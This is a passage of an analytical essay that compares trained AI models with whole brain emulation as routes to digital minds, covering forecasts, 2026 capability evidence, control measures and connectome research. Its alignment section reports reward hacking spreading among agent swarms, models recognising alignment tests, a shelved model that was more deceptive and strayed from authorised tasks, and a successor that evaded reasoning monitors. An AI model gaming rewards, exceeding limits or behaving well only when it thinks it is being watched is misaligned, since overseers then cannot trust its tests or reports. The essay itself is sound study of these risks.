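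Which kind of digital mind comes first also depends on money and time. Machine learning systems already exist and attract enormous investment. Respondents pointed out that brain simulation still lacks the necessary scanning technology and computing power, and that large projects such as the European Human Brain Project missed their goals. One view was that brain emulations would come first only if progress in machine learning stalled.

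A rough calculation suggests that the two sets of answers are consistent. Suppose that brain simulation can produce experience whenever machine learning can, and that machine learning always does so first if it can. Brain simulation then comes first only if it can produce experience and machine learning cannot, which has a probability of 88% minus 70%, or 18%. This is close to the median of 15%, but the match may be partly luck, since the calculation subtracts medians and ignores other systems and the chance that nobody builds any of them.

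Caviola and Saad asked about conscious systems rather than capable ones, so these figures are not estimates of p. A trained model that did most cognitive work without experiencing anything would be advanced AI but not a digital mind. Of the respondents, 89% thought digital minds unlikely to arrive before artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined in the survey as AI that matches or outperforms humans at almost all economically valuable tasks. Some of the doubt about machine learning concerned consciousness, so the chance that machine learning produces advanced AI first is probably higher than 50%. The definition of digital minds also excludes living tissue, so the survey has no figure for cultured neurons or enhanced humans.

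The sample was also selective. Caviola and Saad found many respondents through their own contacts and through groups that already study digital minds or AI policy, and they warn that people who find digital minds plausible or important are probably overrepresented. The mix of respondents matters because different groups gave different estimates. The median estimate of the chance of a digital mind by 2040 was 50% among AI research and policy experts, 35% among philosophers and other academics, and 15% among the seven professional forecasters. Opinion on emulation differed between groups in a similar way in the older survey described earlier.

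Selection bias probably affects how high or low the estimates are more than how the routes rank. Respondents who are enthusiastic about digital minds would give a lower figure for "none ever", but they would not obviously favor machine learning over brain simulation.

The wording of a question can also change the results. When Caviola and Saad asked directly whether digital minds would ever exist, the median was 73%, which implies a 27% chance of "never" rather than 20%. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a 2026 review from the research organization RAND, describes a larger effect. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labor. Some of that gap reflects the time needed to put machines to work, but 69 years is a long time between such similar milestones.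 The review also notes that forecasters have tended to place AGI about 15 to 25 years away, regardless of when they made the forecast.

### Roadmaps and trend extrapolation

Trend forecasts start from something measurable, such as computing power, and estimate when it will reach the level a route needs. The RAND review covers several such forecasts for AGI. Ajeya Cotra's "Biological Anchors" model compares the computation needed to train an AI with quantities from biology, such as the computation a brain performs in a lifetime. In 2020 the model's median date was around 2050, and two years later Cotra's own median moved to around 2040. A model from the research group Epoch AI replaces the biological comparisons with the observed relationship between computing power and the performance of trained models, and its median is around 2033.

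Such models are fragile because modest changes to their inputs can move the predicted date by decades. Forecasts based on test scores have a further problem because AI systems often reach top scores on a test within two years of its release, and test questions leak into training data. After that, a rising score may be weak evidence of greater ability.

Another approach bases the estimate on how long people have been trying, not on technical details. The RAND review describes a version by Tom Davidson that builds on Laplace's law of succession. After n failures, the simplest form of the law gives the next attempt a 1/(n + 2) chance of success, and the next m attempts an m/(n + m + 1) chance of at least one success.

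This simple form is unreliable for comparing routes. If each year counts as one attempt and AI research began with the Dartmouth workshop of 1956, AI has had 70 failures and has a 30% chance of success in the next 30 years. If work on emulation began with the 2007 workshop behind the 2008 roadmap, emulation has had only 19 failures and has a 60% chance. The formula gives emulation the higher chance only because people have been attempting it for fewer years. Davidson's version has separate settings for the difficulty of the first attempt and for what counts as an attempt, and those settings would determine the result of a comparison between routes.

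For emulation, the RAND review attributes an estimate of about a 50% chance by 2064 to Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap. That attribution appears to be wrong. The roadmap's computing chapter gives the earliest dates when $1 million would buy enough processing power for a human emulation. If the emulation has to model the electrical behavior of each part of a neuron, the date is 2033 if supercomputer trends continue and 2068 if ordinary computer trends do. Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that human emulation should be possible before mid-century if that much detail is enough. They were estimating when the hardware would be affordable, not the probability that somebody would succeed.

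The 2064 figure matches a later paper, Sandberg's *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (2014). The mistake is easy to make because Sandberg worked on both papers. The RAND researchers disclose that language models drafted most of their review and that they had to correct wrong citations in the drafts, but nothing shows that this error arose that way.

Sandberg's model resembles the "and" node in Barrett and Baum's tree, but with dates instead of probabilities. It generates 100,000 imaginary histories. In each one, the computer randomly picks how much detail an emulation needs, a budget between $1 million and $1 billion, a future path for computing costs, and dates when scanning and neuroscience are ready. Emulation arrives when the last requirement does:

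**T = max(T for hardware, T for scanning, T for neuroscience)**

Scanning and neuroscience share a starting date in each history, so the model does allow for some dependence between them.

The 50% chance by 2064 assumes that emulation eventually arrives. In 20% of the model's histories, computers never become powerful enough, so the overall chance by 2064 is about 40%. With an older set of data on computing costs, the median is earlier, at 2059, but 51% of the histories never reach emulation, so the overall chance by 2059 is only about 25%.

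Both versions assume that the cost of computing will level off. *Computing Cost Floor Soon*, a post on the economist Robin Hanson's blog, objected to this. Sandberg also tried a curve with no such limit. Although the limit was a pessimistic assumption, removing it moved the median later, to 2115, because the new curve followed the slow long-run trend and missed the faster improvement after 2000. All these versions also assume that scientists can eventually turn a scan into a working model. Sandberg advised treating the predictions with great caution because many of the inputs were his own guesses.

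### The relative order

The survey and the trend forecasts both put trained models ahead of whole brain emulation. According to the RAND review, prediction markets and forecasting models based on computing power now center on the 2030s for AGI. Emulation forecasts are later, and *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 memo, finds almost no overlap between the two sets of dates. A fault tree can't rank the routes until someone supplies probabilities, but it shows why emulation is likely to come later. Emulation needs several difficult technologies, and advanced AI could speed up all of them.

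This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the methods share inputs. Survey respondents cited AI timelines and investment trends as reasons for their answers. Barrett and Baum based their list of routes largely on Bostrom's book, and he also co-wrote the emulation roadmap. If they have all overlooked the same obstacle to trained models, comparing their results will not reveal it.

The gap between trained models and emulation is still large. In Sandberg's model, emulation has about a 2% chance of arriving before 2040, or 5% with the older data, counting the histories in which it never arrives. If trained models become advanced AI by 2040, these figures are upper limits on the model's probability that emulation comes first. The difference between the two figures is too small to trust, but both are far below the roughly 27% that emulation needed to outrank trained models in the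 earlier example.

The survey also doesn't show that brain simulation, at 15%, is more likely to come first than other computer systems, at 10%. Rewording the question about "never" moved the median by seven points, more than the five-point gap between these estimates. The two estimates for possibility in principle, 88% and 85%, are even closer.

None of these methods has yet produced an estimate for cultured neurons, enhanced human minds or hybrids that include living tissue. Barrett and Baum's tree has no branch for them, Caviola and Saad's definition excludes living tissue, and the trend forecasts concern computers. The absence of these routes from the forecasts is not evidence that their p is low, so any estimate has to start from what the technologies can do now.

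## Trained digital models

Trained models already do a great deal of paid cognitive work, so most of the evidence about their risks comes from working systems. That evidence has gaps, partly because developers keep their strongest models and many of their measurements private.

### Capability at the end of 2026

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) introduced a useful measure of how close trained models are to advanced AI. It gives AI agents freelance projects that clients paid for. According to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news article about the index, the index has 240 projects in 23 fields, including architecture, animation and data analysis, and the median project took a professional 11.5 hours. Human judges compare the agent's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The score is the share of projects that pass.

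In October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. By July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 held the record at 16.1%. In November, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), compared with about 21% for the next-best models in its table.

Better models explain only part of this rise. 新智元 reports that in the July round, the evaluators added a second agent that inspected each piece of work as a demanding client would and sent it back for correction. They also let Fable 5 spend up to $150 per project, compared with $50 for the other models. Progress is also uneven across benchmarks. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) highlights Fable 5.2's large gain on the Remote Labor Index but notes that some other benchmarks barely moved.

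Office work is harder to test because it depends on unwritten context. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) used graphic design, planning research projects and other tasks from its authors' workplace, the research group Epoch AI. The leading models earned 65% of the available marks on average. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including the two in its title, and none met Epoch's standard for its employees. These results suggest that the public models of late 2026 are not quite advanced AI.

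Ordinary benchmarks make models look closer than this. Hong and colleagues point out that benchmarks favor tasks that are easy to grade, and that developers sometimes train models with a particular test in mind. METR, which evaluates AI models, gives a programming example in *Notes*, its page of short updates. Roughly half of the code changes that passed a well-known benchmark's automatic tests in early 2026 were not good enough for the software's maintainers to accept.

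### The pace of improvement

A base model learns by predicting text, and its pretraining loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's record of this loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyzed the figures for METR. The figures cover 13 models tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times faster. Assuming the loss uses natural logarithms, as is normal, the models' perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options they are choosing among, fell by 2% a year in the first period and 14% a year in the second.

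The acceleration could be temporary. In *gw's Shortform*, LessWrong user gw (2026) suggests that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the steep part of the curve reflects OpenAI catching up, and the curve should flatten. gw doesn't claim to know that this is true, but presents it as the explanation that others need to rule out.

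Loss also doesn't measure what a model gains from later training. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two older OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for good results. Epoch AI examined four broader measures of ability and found that progress on three of them sped up around the time developers began using more reinforcement learning and letting models reason at length. Progress did not speed up on the fourth, which allowed models no outside tools and only five attempts to submit working code. Progress may therefore be fastest on the kinds of work that developers train for.

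The most important question about pace is whether AI is now speeding up AI research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined this with unusual access to the company. According to Cotra's summary, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), capabilities at Anthropic improved about twice as fast between October 2025 and October 2026 as in the year before, and AI automation is probably the main reason the faster pace has lasted.

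Cotra, who works at METR but did not see the unredacted report, estimates how much AI must be helping researchers for this to be true. Capabilities depend on computing power as well as on better algorithms. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the overall pace. She uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty. Algorithms in turn come from researchers' labor and from computing power for experiments. In a simple model that gives the two equal weight,

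**research output = √(labor × experiment compute)**

so labor has to rise by the square of the speed-up, or about 4 to 9 times. Easy discoveries also run out sooner when research goes faster, which raises her estimate to around 10. Anthropic staff informally report a figure of about 12.

Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. The blogger nostalgebraist (2024) offers a rival explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running page of comments that now covers the METR report. Perhaps OpenAI and Anthropic both got the same one-time boost from reinforcement learning, and Anthropic got it later. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when reasoning models appeared and AI agents were too weak to help much with research.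 Anthropic's models sped up by a similar amount in late 2025.

If AI research assistance is the cause, progress could compound, and Cotra's simplest extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. Davidson (2026) is more cautious in *Updates from METR report*. He divides the feedback loop into three links: better models supply more research labor, more labor increases total research effort, and more effort produces better models. METR's report greatly strengthened his belief in the first link, but the second could still weaken if researchers run short of computing power for experiments. He concludes that full automation of AI research is closer than he had thought, and that a subsequent intelligence explosion is more likely than he had thought but far from inevitable.

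### Effective compute and what could slow it

Genewein and colleagues take a longer view. They estimate the growth of effective compute, which combines the amount of computing hardware with how efficiently programs use it. Over the past decade, each dollar has bought about 1.5 times as much computing power every year, spending on hardware has grown about 2.5 times a year, and better algorithms have made each unit of computing power go about three times as far. Multiplying these gives

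**1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25**

which they round down to a tenfold increase each year. Ten years of that would multiply effective compute by 10 billion.

Each factor is uncertain, and the errors multiply. Genewein and colleagues cite another estimate of sixfold algorithmic progress a year, which would double the total to 22.5. If spending stopped growing, the other two factors would still give 4.5. Even at a fourfold yearly improvement, a task that costs $1 billion in computing today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten.

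However, effective compute is only an input. If each equal step in ability takes ten times as much effective compute as the last, tenfold yearly growth produces steady progress rather than an explosion. Genewein and colleagues also list seven frictions that could slow this route and factors that might offset them.

| Friction | How it could slow progress | What could offset it |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Developers run out of good text to train on | Simulations and data that models generate |
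| Resources | Money, chips or energy cannot keep growing fast enough | Income from AI; greater efficiency |
| Limits of neural networks | Large trained networks never reach human level | New designs |
| Harder research | The easy discoveries run out | AI that makes researchers more productive |
| Abstraction | Models trained on human concepts cannot form new ones | Learning from interaction; large groups of models |
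| Evaluation | Nobody can grade superhuman work quickly and well | AI help with grading |
| Deliberate slowdown | Accidents, misuse or public anger lead to limits | Economic and international competition |

Most of these would delay advanced AI without making another route more likely to arrive first. A shortage of chips or electricity, for example, would also hold back brain emulation. The main exceptions are a hard limit on what neural networks can do and a slowdown aimed only at trained models, such as the ban on superintelligence that some members of the US Congress have proposed.

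Genewein and colleagues report a fairly broad consensus that today's standard training methods are not enough for human-level AI. Researchers are working on missing pieces such as longer memory and the ability to keep learning after release. But a system with those additions would still be a trained model, so the consensus is mostly a reason to expect delay. The illustrative value of 0.95 for p in the earlier example now looks reasonable, unless another route is much closer than the forecasts suggest.

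### How one failure becomes many

The chance of catastrophe, c, depends on what happens when something goes wrong. The advantages that Genewein and colleagues find in digital minds grow with computing power, and each of these advantages can also make a failure larger.

Today's models can read several books in seconds. An agent that reads and writes this fast can act on thousands of documents or accounts before a person has checked the first. Faster internal processing also makes supervision harder. If an agent worked 50 times as fast as its supervisor, it would finish a 40-hour work week in 48 minutes. A very large working memory lets a model use more information in a decision than a reviewer could read. A program is also not tied to one machine, so switching off a computer may not stop it. Genewein and colleagues suggest that future systems might move while running, or spread themselves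 over many kinds of hardware.

Copying has the largest effect because it removes the independence that protects human organizations. Suppose a company has 1,000 employees, and each has a separate 1% chance of badly mishandling some rare situation. About ten of them will get it wrong, and the chance that most of them do is practically zero. If the company instead uses 1,000 copies of a model, and the model has a 1% chance of having a flaw that makes it fail in that situation, the average number of failures is still ten, but either all 1,000 copies fail together or none do.

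Adding a second copy to check the first does not help much in that case. Two independent reviewers who each miss 1% of errors would together miss only 0.01%, while two copies with the same blind spot would still miss 1%. Real copies fall between these two cases because they work from different instructions and their answers are partly random.

Identical models can pool the changes that each copy's experience makes to its internal numbers, which can spread one copy's flaw to the rest. If one copy finds a way to earn rewards without doing the job, and its developer trains on the pooled experience, every copy could learn to do the same. Developers can spread corrections the same way, which is an advantage over retraining 1,000 people. But this helps only if someone notices the flaw and finds the right correction before the copies do serious harm.

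These advantages make trained models score badly on speed, which is the time people have to respond after the first signs of danger. Once a dangerous ability exists, how fast it spreads depends mainly on how many chips are available and who controls them.

### Evidence on alignment from 2026

Agents can spread bad behavior even without pooled training. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (2026), Vaid reports 17 experiments with six leading models and about 20,000 agents. He preregistered them, so he could not pick the most striking analysis afterward. Among agents that rarely cheated when working alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Rejecting the teammate's cheat did little to prevent this, and the cheating carried over to new tasks. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared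 with 2% of the others.

A risk profile based on testing agents one at a time can therefore badly underestimate how much a team of them will cheat. Most of the agents in the 94% would have looked honest in a solo test. However, the experiments concern cheating on tasks, and a model that copies a shortcut would not necessarily seek power or cause a disaster.

Another weakness of tests is that models increasingly recognize them. METR describes a study in which Girit, Hariharan and Shor had AI investigators explore 19 alignment evaluations and 36 capability evaluations. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because an environment looked fake or a task looked like bait. The UK AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment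 evaluation in 96% of cases.

An example with invented numbers shows how much this could matter. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of being badly misaligned, and a test catches 90% of misaligned models that do not detect it. Safe models always pass. If no misaligned model detects the test, a model that passes has about a 1% chance of being misaligned. But if misaligned models detect the test 96% of the time, and behave well whenever they do, the test catches only 3.6% of them. A model that passes then still has a 9.7% chance of being misaligned, so the test provides almost no reassurance.

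That is close to the worst case. The 96% figure does not show that Mythos 5.2 changed its behavior, because a model may suspect a test and still behave as it would have anyway. To find out, researchers need to compare what models do when they suspect a test with what they do when they don't, and cases where they don't are becoming rarer.

Some of the evidence comes from developers' own decisions. Reuters (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026. Saachi Jain, who leads safety at OpenAI, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorized tasks. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. The successor's safety documentation, which Mowshowitz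 quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), reports more signs that the model detected when it was being tested and, in some tests, more success at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

Problems have also appeared outside planned tests of alignment, since agents from leading developers exceeded their authorized limits several times during 2026.

Trained models give plenty of warning signs, but the signs are hard to interpret. Cheating and deception already show up in ordinary use, so no one has to infer them from theory. But a falling rate of bad behavior in tests could mean either that models are safer or that they are better at recognizing tests. Outsiders also depend on what companies choose to publish. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that AI companies rarely share their loss data, although Anthropic, where he is chief science officer,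 has now followed OpenAI in doing so.

### Means of control

Trained models already exist, so researchers can study their dangers by experiment. They can run a model thousands of times, change one thing in its training and see what happens. Nobody can do this yet with a human brain emulation. The ability to experiment is a strong reason to expect a high t, the share of risk that an extra unit of effort removes. However, the field's size lowers t, because many people are already working on the easier problems.

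Reading a model's internal states could get around test awareness, since it might reveal deception that the model's behavior hides. Anthropic's interpretability team had aimed for years to explain fully how neural networks work. In December, Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that the team would shift toward safety work that could be useful within 18 months. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms had proved difficult. Translating its internal activity into text was going better, and such tools were forming the basis of monitors that Anthropic already runs on its products.

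The change probably raises t in the short run, because a rough monitor already in use prevents more harm than a perfect explanation that comes too late. But it also makes it less likely that anyone will soon be able to inspect a model and confirm that its goals are safe. Lindsey's team does not yet consider the new tools reliable enough to use as a main safeguard.

Developers can also delay a release or reverse one. Nolan's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (2026) reports that Anthropic at first judged its Mythos model too dangerous for the public, then in June 2026 released a version called Fable 5 with added protections. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) explains that the US Commerce Department soon used export controls to force Anthropic to suspend access to both Fable 5 and Mythos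 5. The suspension lasted from June 12 to July 1.

The episode shows that a government can take a leading model away from its users within days. This was possible because Anthropic held the only copies. A company that publishes a model's weights for anyone to download cannot recall them. Withholding a release also doesn't reduce the danger from a model that the developer keeps using internally, and this limitation matters more as AI takes over more AI research.

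Pachocki has proposed that companies adopt common limits that would apply before release, based on pretraining loss and other measurements. Companies would not pass each limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan agrees that companies must avoid AI that improves itself without human oversight, but he sees drawbacks in using loss as the limit. Lorica describes two of Anthropic's concerns, that companies could respond by relying more on reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own, and that they could spend the waiting time inventing better training methods and then move ahead faster.

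US states have begun to require some of this work. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) describes rules in New York and California that require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, within 72 hours in New York and 15 days in California. Illinois will go further by requiring annual independent audits from 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026). If AI development continues at its 2026 pace, models may change substantially before those audits begin. The quality of the available tests will also limit what the audits can detect.

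The moral status of trained models may eventually limit the use of these controls. Most respondents to the digital minds survey described earlier thought it likely that machine learning could in principle produce subjective experience. If it did, deceiving a model to test it or retraining it against its preferences might wrong it. Switching it off could be less serious than killing an animal, since operators can save a copy and resume it later. But the number of victims could be far larger, because anyone who mistreated one such model could mistreat a million copies.

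### How likely catastrophe is

Some prominent alignment researchers think the risk is high and near. *'Sock puppets'* (Forbes Australia, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, who helped pioneer training AI from human feedback, told an audience in Toronto in November 2026 that he saw a "high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". He worries that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading. Vaid's experiments fit this concern, although cheating on a task falls far short of a takeover.

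Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade above 10%. The Center for AI Safety reports this personal estimate in *AISN #81* (2026) and adds that he considers current models low-risk, so he seems to be worried about future models. His estimate is hard to compare with Christiano's, since Christiano gave no number and an AI could take over without killing everyone.

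Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect slower and much less dramatic change. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that a new method changes society only after companies turn it into products and people reorganize their work around them, a process that took decades with electricity. Adoption is even slower where mistakes can do serious harm, as in medicine. They also distinguish intelligence from power, arguing that even a very capable system can do only what people give it the means to do, and that people can limit its access, monitor it and audit it, as they do with other risky technologies.

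The gap between models' benchmark scores and their performance on office work at Epoch supports them. So does the need for experiments, since even very fast digital researchers have to wait for results. But the leading score on the Remote Labor Index rose about sixteenfold in 13 months, which leaves institutions little time to adjust.

Their argument is weakest when applied to AI companies. An AI company can use a new model for its own research on the day training ends, without waiting for hospitals or banks to adopt it. If METR is right about Anthropic, AI is already having its largest effect inside AI companies, and a serious failure could occur there before the rest of the economy adopts the technology. The disagreement therefore depends heavily on whether Davidson's feedback loop keeps strengthening or runs short of computing power, which the public evidence cannot yet settle.

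The case for giving trained models priority holds even if the higher risk estimates are wrong. If the chance of catastrophe were 1% instead of the 10% used in the earlier example, and nothing else changed, the next unit of effort would still be worth 3.8 times as much on trained models as on whole brain emulation. The gap would probably be wider, because anyone who expects slow adoption and human oversight to keep trained models safe should expect the same factors to make emulations safer too.

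## Whole brain emulation

Whole brain emulation would run on computer chips, as trained models do, so it shares many of their dangers, including easy copying. The biggest difference is that nobody has built one. In *Building Brains on a Computer*, a companion essay to the 2025 report on the state of brain emulation, Schons lists what he thinks any emulation must include: a wiring diagram, accurate neural activity, changes in the wiring as the brain learns, and some of the other cells and hormones that influence neurons. No existing model of any animal has all of these, not even models of the worm *C. elegans*, which has about 300 neurons. The evidence about this route therefore comes from partial models of small animals and from cost estimates.

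### From a brain to a running program

Before anyone scans a brain, researchers need to record the activity of living neurons. They use electrodes or, in animals, proteins that make active neurons glow. The recordings later help them set the emulation's parameters and test it.

Scanning destroys the brain, because technicians have to cut it into slices tens of nanometers thick for electron microscopes. Software then traces every neuron from one slice to the next. People correct its mistakes, which are mostly splitting one neuron into pieces or merging two into one.

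Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the images of a human brain would take up 2 to 2.8 zettabytes, enough to fill at least two billion one-terabyte drives. The brain has a volume of about 1.2 million cubic millimeters, and each cubic millimeter contains 10¹⁵ cubes that measure 10 nanometers on a side. The finished wiring map would be far smaller, at a few petabytes (thousands of terabytes).

A newer method, expansion microscopy, swells the tissue in a gel to about 20 times its original width, so ordinary light microscopes can show the connections. Fluorescent labels can also mark particular proteins at a synapse, the junction where one neuron signals to another. Electron microscopes show a synapse's shape but little of its chemistry, which helps determine the synapse's strength.

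The next step is to turn the map into equations. In the simplest common model, the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, the voltage V follows

**τ dV/dt = −(V − V₀) + RI**

where V₀ is the resting voltage, I is the incoming current, R is the cell's resistance, and τ sets how slowly the charge leaks away. When V reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and V resets. More detailed models divide each neuron into compartments, at perhaps 100 times the computing cost, and nobody yet knows how much detail is enough. Researchers adjust the numbers until the model reproduces their recordings, then test it on recordings they held back. They can also connect it to a simulated body and compare its behavior with the animal's.

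### Why the learning rules are harder than the wiring

An emulation also needs rules for how its neurons and connections change. Without them, it might respond as the original person would for seconds or minutes, but it could not form a lasting memory. The 2026 memo that compared the likely dates of emulation and advanced AI sorts these rules by how long the changes take. Researchers know less about the rules for slower changes.

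| Time | What changes | State of knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Milliseconds | A neuron's response to its inputs | Well-established physics |
| Up to a few seconds | A synapse's temporary strength | Working models exist |
| Minutes to hours | A synapse's lasting strength | Models fit laboratory tests, but may not fit natural activity |
| Days to weeks | Which synapses exist | Least understood |

Wiring is difficult to map mostly because there is so much of it. Preserved tissue stays still, so technicians can take years to image it. To work out a learning rule, however, researchers need to know a synapse's state before and after it changes, and what influenced it in between. The microscopes that show enough detail work on dead tissue, so researchers can observe each synapse at only one point in time.

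One way around this is to grow neurons in a dish, stimulate them in a known way, preserve them at a chosen moment and measure what changed. The memo estimates that each measurement would cost $30 to $100. A million measurements would cost about $100 million and a hundred million would cost $5 billion to $10 billion, but nobody knows how many are needed. Simulating the molecules inside a synapse would avoid the laboratory work, but each simulated measurement would currently cost at least $20,000. Most of the expense might fall on the first emulation, because people probably differ more in their wiring than in their learning rules.

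Small errors in the rules could matter a great deal. Benzodiazepines impair memory formation and sleep loss disrupts learning, though neither begins by rewiring the brain. By contrast, people who lose large amounts of brain tissue can often still think and speak. The memo concludes that a copy with slightly wrong rules would probably resemble a person on long-term medication, who is coherent but learns and feels differently. This is an analogy that no one has yet tested, even in a worm.

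### How far the work has got

Researchers have not recorded 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain at once. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the best results are about 80% of the brain in a larval zebrafish and half of the nervous system in *C. elegans*. The largest recordings in mice sample a million neurons about 20 times a second, or about 20 million readings a second. Schons calculates that a human brain would need 17.2 trillion readings a second, 860,000 times as many. For large brains, scientists will have to infer most neurons' behavior from their structure and chemistry, and they do not yet know how.

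Wiring maps have advanced faster. In September 2026, an international team published a map of a male fruit fly's brain and nerve cord, the largest brain map so far, according to Google Research's *A connectomics milestone*. The MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026) reports that the map contains 166,700 neurons of 11,710 types and took the equivalent of 44 years of human labor, or about half an hour per neuron. At that rate, mapping a human brain's 86 billion neurons would take 23 million working years, and human neurons are larger and harder to trace.

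Automation is reducing this labor. Schons describes a Google tool, PATHFINDER, that cuts human proofreading by a factor of about 80. Costs have also fallen, from about $16,500 per neuron for the first worm map to about $100 in recent work on small animals. At $100 per neuron, mapping a human brain would still cost $8.6 trillion. The cost per neuron would have to fall to one cent to bring the total down to about $1 billion. The largest sample of human brain mapped at this resolution is about one cubic millimeter, and people had fully checked only 104 of its neurons when Zanichelli and colleagues wrote.

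Computers can already simulate as many neurons as a human brain has. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu et al., 2026) describes a simulation of 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses on a Chinese supercomputer, but the model does not reproduce any person's wiring. The researchers used brain scans to divide the cortex into 18,432 blocks, averaging almost 900,000 neurons each, and to estimate how strongly the blocks connect. They then drew the strengths and delays of individual synapses at random, and left out learning because the biological evidence was insufficient.

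The random connections also save memory, because the program can regenerate each synapse from a random number generator when a signal arrives instead of storing it. In a test on part of the brain, this and other compression cut memory use to 21.8% of the original. A real person's synapses would not follow a random number generator, so an emulation would have to store them. Feng and colleagues have shown that the hardware can handle this many neurons, which is useful for studying disorders such as epilepsy, but their result is little help in predicting when a person could be copied.

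### The fly demonstrations

Public excitement about emulation in 2026 came mainly from work on fruit flies. In March, the startup Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walked, groomed itself and ate, and its chief executive announced that the company had uploaded a fruit fly.

Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explains what happened in the video. Eon combined an existing model of about 140,000 brain neurons with an existing simulated body. When the body touches sugar or virtual dust, the program activates the matching sensory neurons. The program runs the brain model for 15 milliseconds, reads a few selected neurons that normally send commands to the body, moves the body for 15 milliseconds, and repeats the loop. The engineers chose by hand how strongly each of these selected neurons affects movement. Eon Systems acknowledges that the model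 largely lacks learning, hormones and internal states such as hunger, and that most of the visual activity on screen barely affects the fly's behavior.

The brain model only sends a signal such as "forward" or "turn" to a controller that other researchers had already trained to imitate walking flies. In a living fly, about 15,000 neurons in the nerve cord do the controller's job. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* therefore argues that a short script could replace the brain model and produce much the same video by telling the simulated fly to groom if there is dust, eat if there is sugar, and otherwise walk.

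The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* describes an experiment by Bing Wen Brunton's team at the University of Washington that supports this criticism. The team connected a model of a worm's nervous system to a fly's body and used reinforcement learning to train a network between them. The fly walked realistically even though its brain was modeled on a worm's. Eon says it set its own system's connections by hand, but in both systems a component trained on real flies produces much of the behavior. Philip Shiu, Eon's head of engineering, told The Transmitter that the company's virtual fly was not a full copy and that he might prefer to call it an embodied model.

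The male fly map prompted another wave of projects in September. According to Gizmodo's *Google Mapped a Fruit Fly's Brain* (2026), one developer used it to play the video game Doom and another to play Super Mario 64, in which Mario repeatedly bumped into walls. Mineault's *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026) examined the code behind such projects where he could find it. Most did not use the wiring to turn what the fly senses into movement. The fly that played the rhythm game Beat Saber had been overtrained on one song and made little use of what it saw. Other projects put a flexible trained program on top of the map or adjusted the map's connections by training, either of which can make the original wiring irrelevant.

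Mineault also explains what a wiring map leaves out. It can be written as a table in which A_ij is the number of synapses from neuron j to neuron i, with a minus sign if they inhibit. In the brain model that Eon started from, Shiu and colleagues set the strength of every connection to

**w_ij = g × A_ij**

with one constant, g, for the entire brain, and gave every neuron the same threshold and timing. Real synapses and neurons vary in all of these ways. Even so, activating the model's sugar-sensing neurons set off the fly's feeding response, so wiring alone carries real information about simple, inborn behavior. It probably carries less about mammals, whose brains depend more on learning.

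The new map could lead to better tests because it includes the nerve cord. Researchers may be able to connect a simulated brain to a simulated body without using a controller that already produces walking. They could then replace the fly's wiring with random wiring and see whether the behavior gets worse.

### Cost and timing

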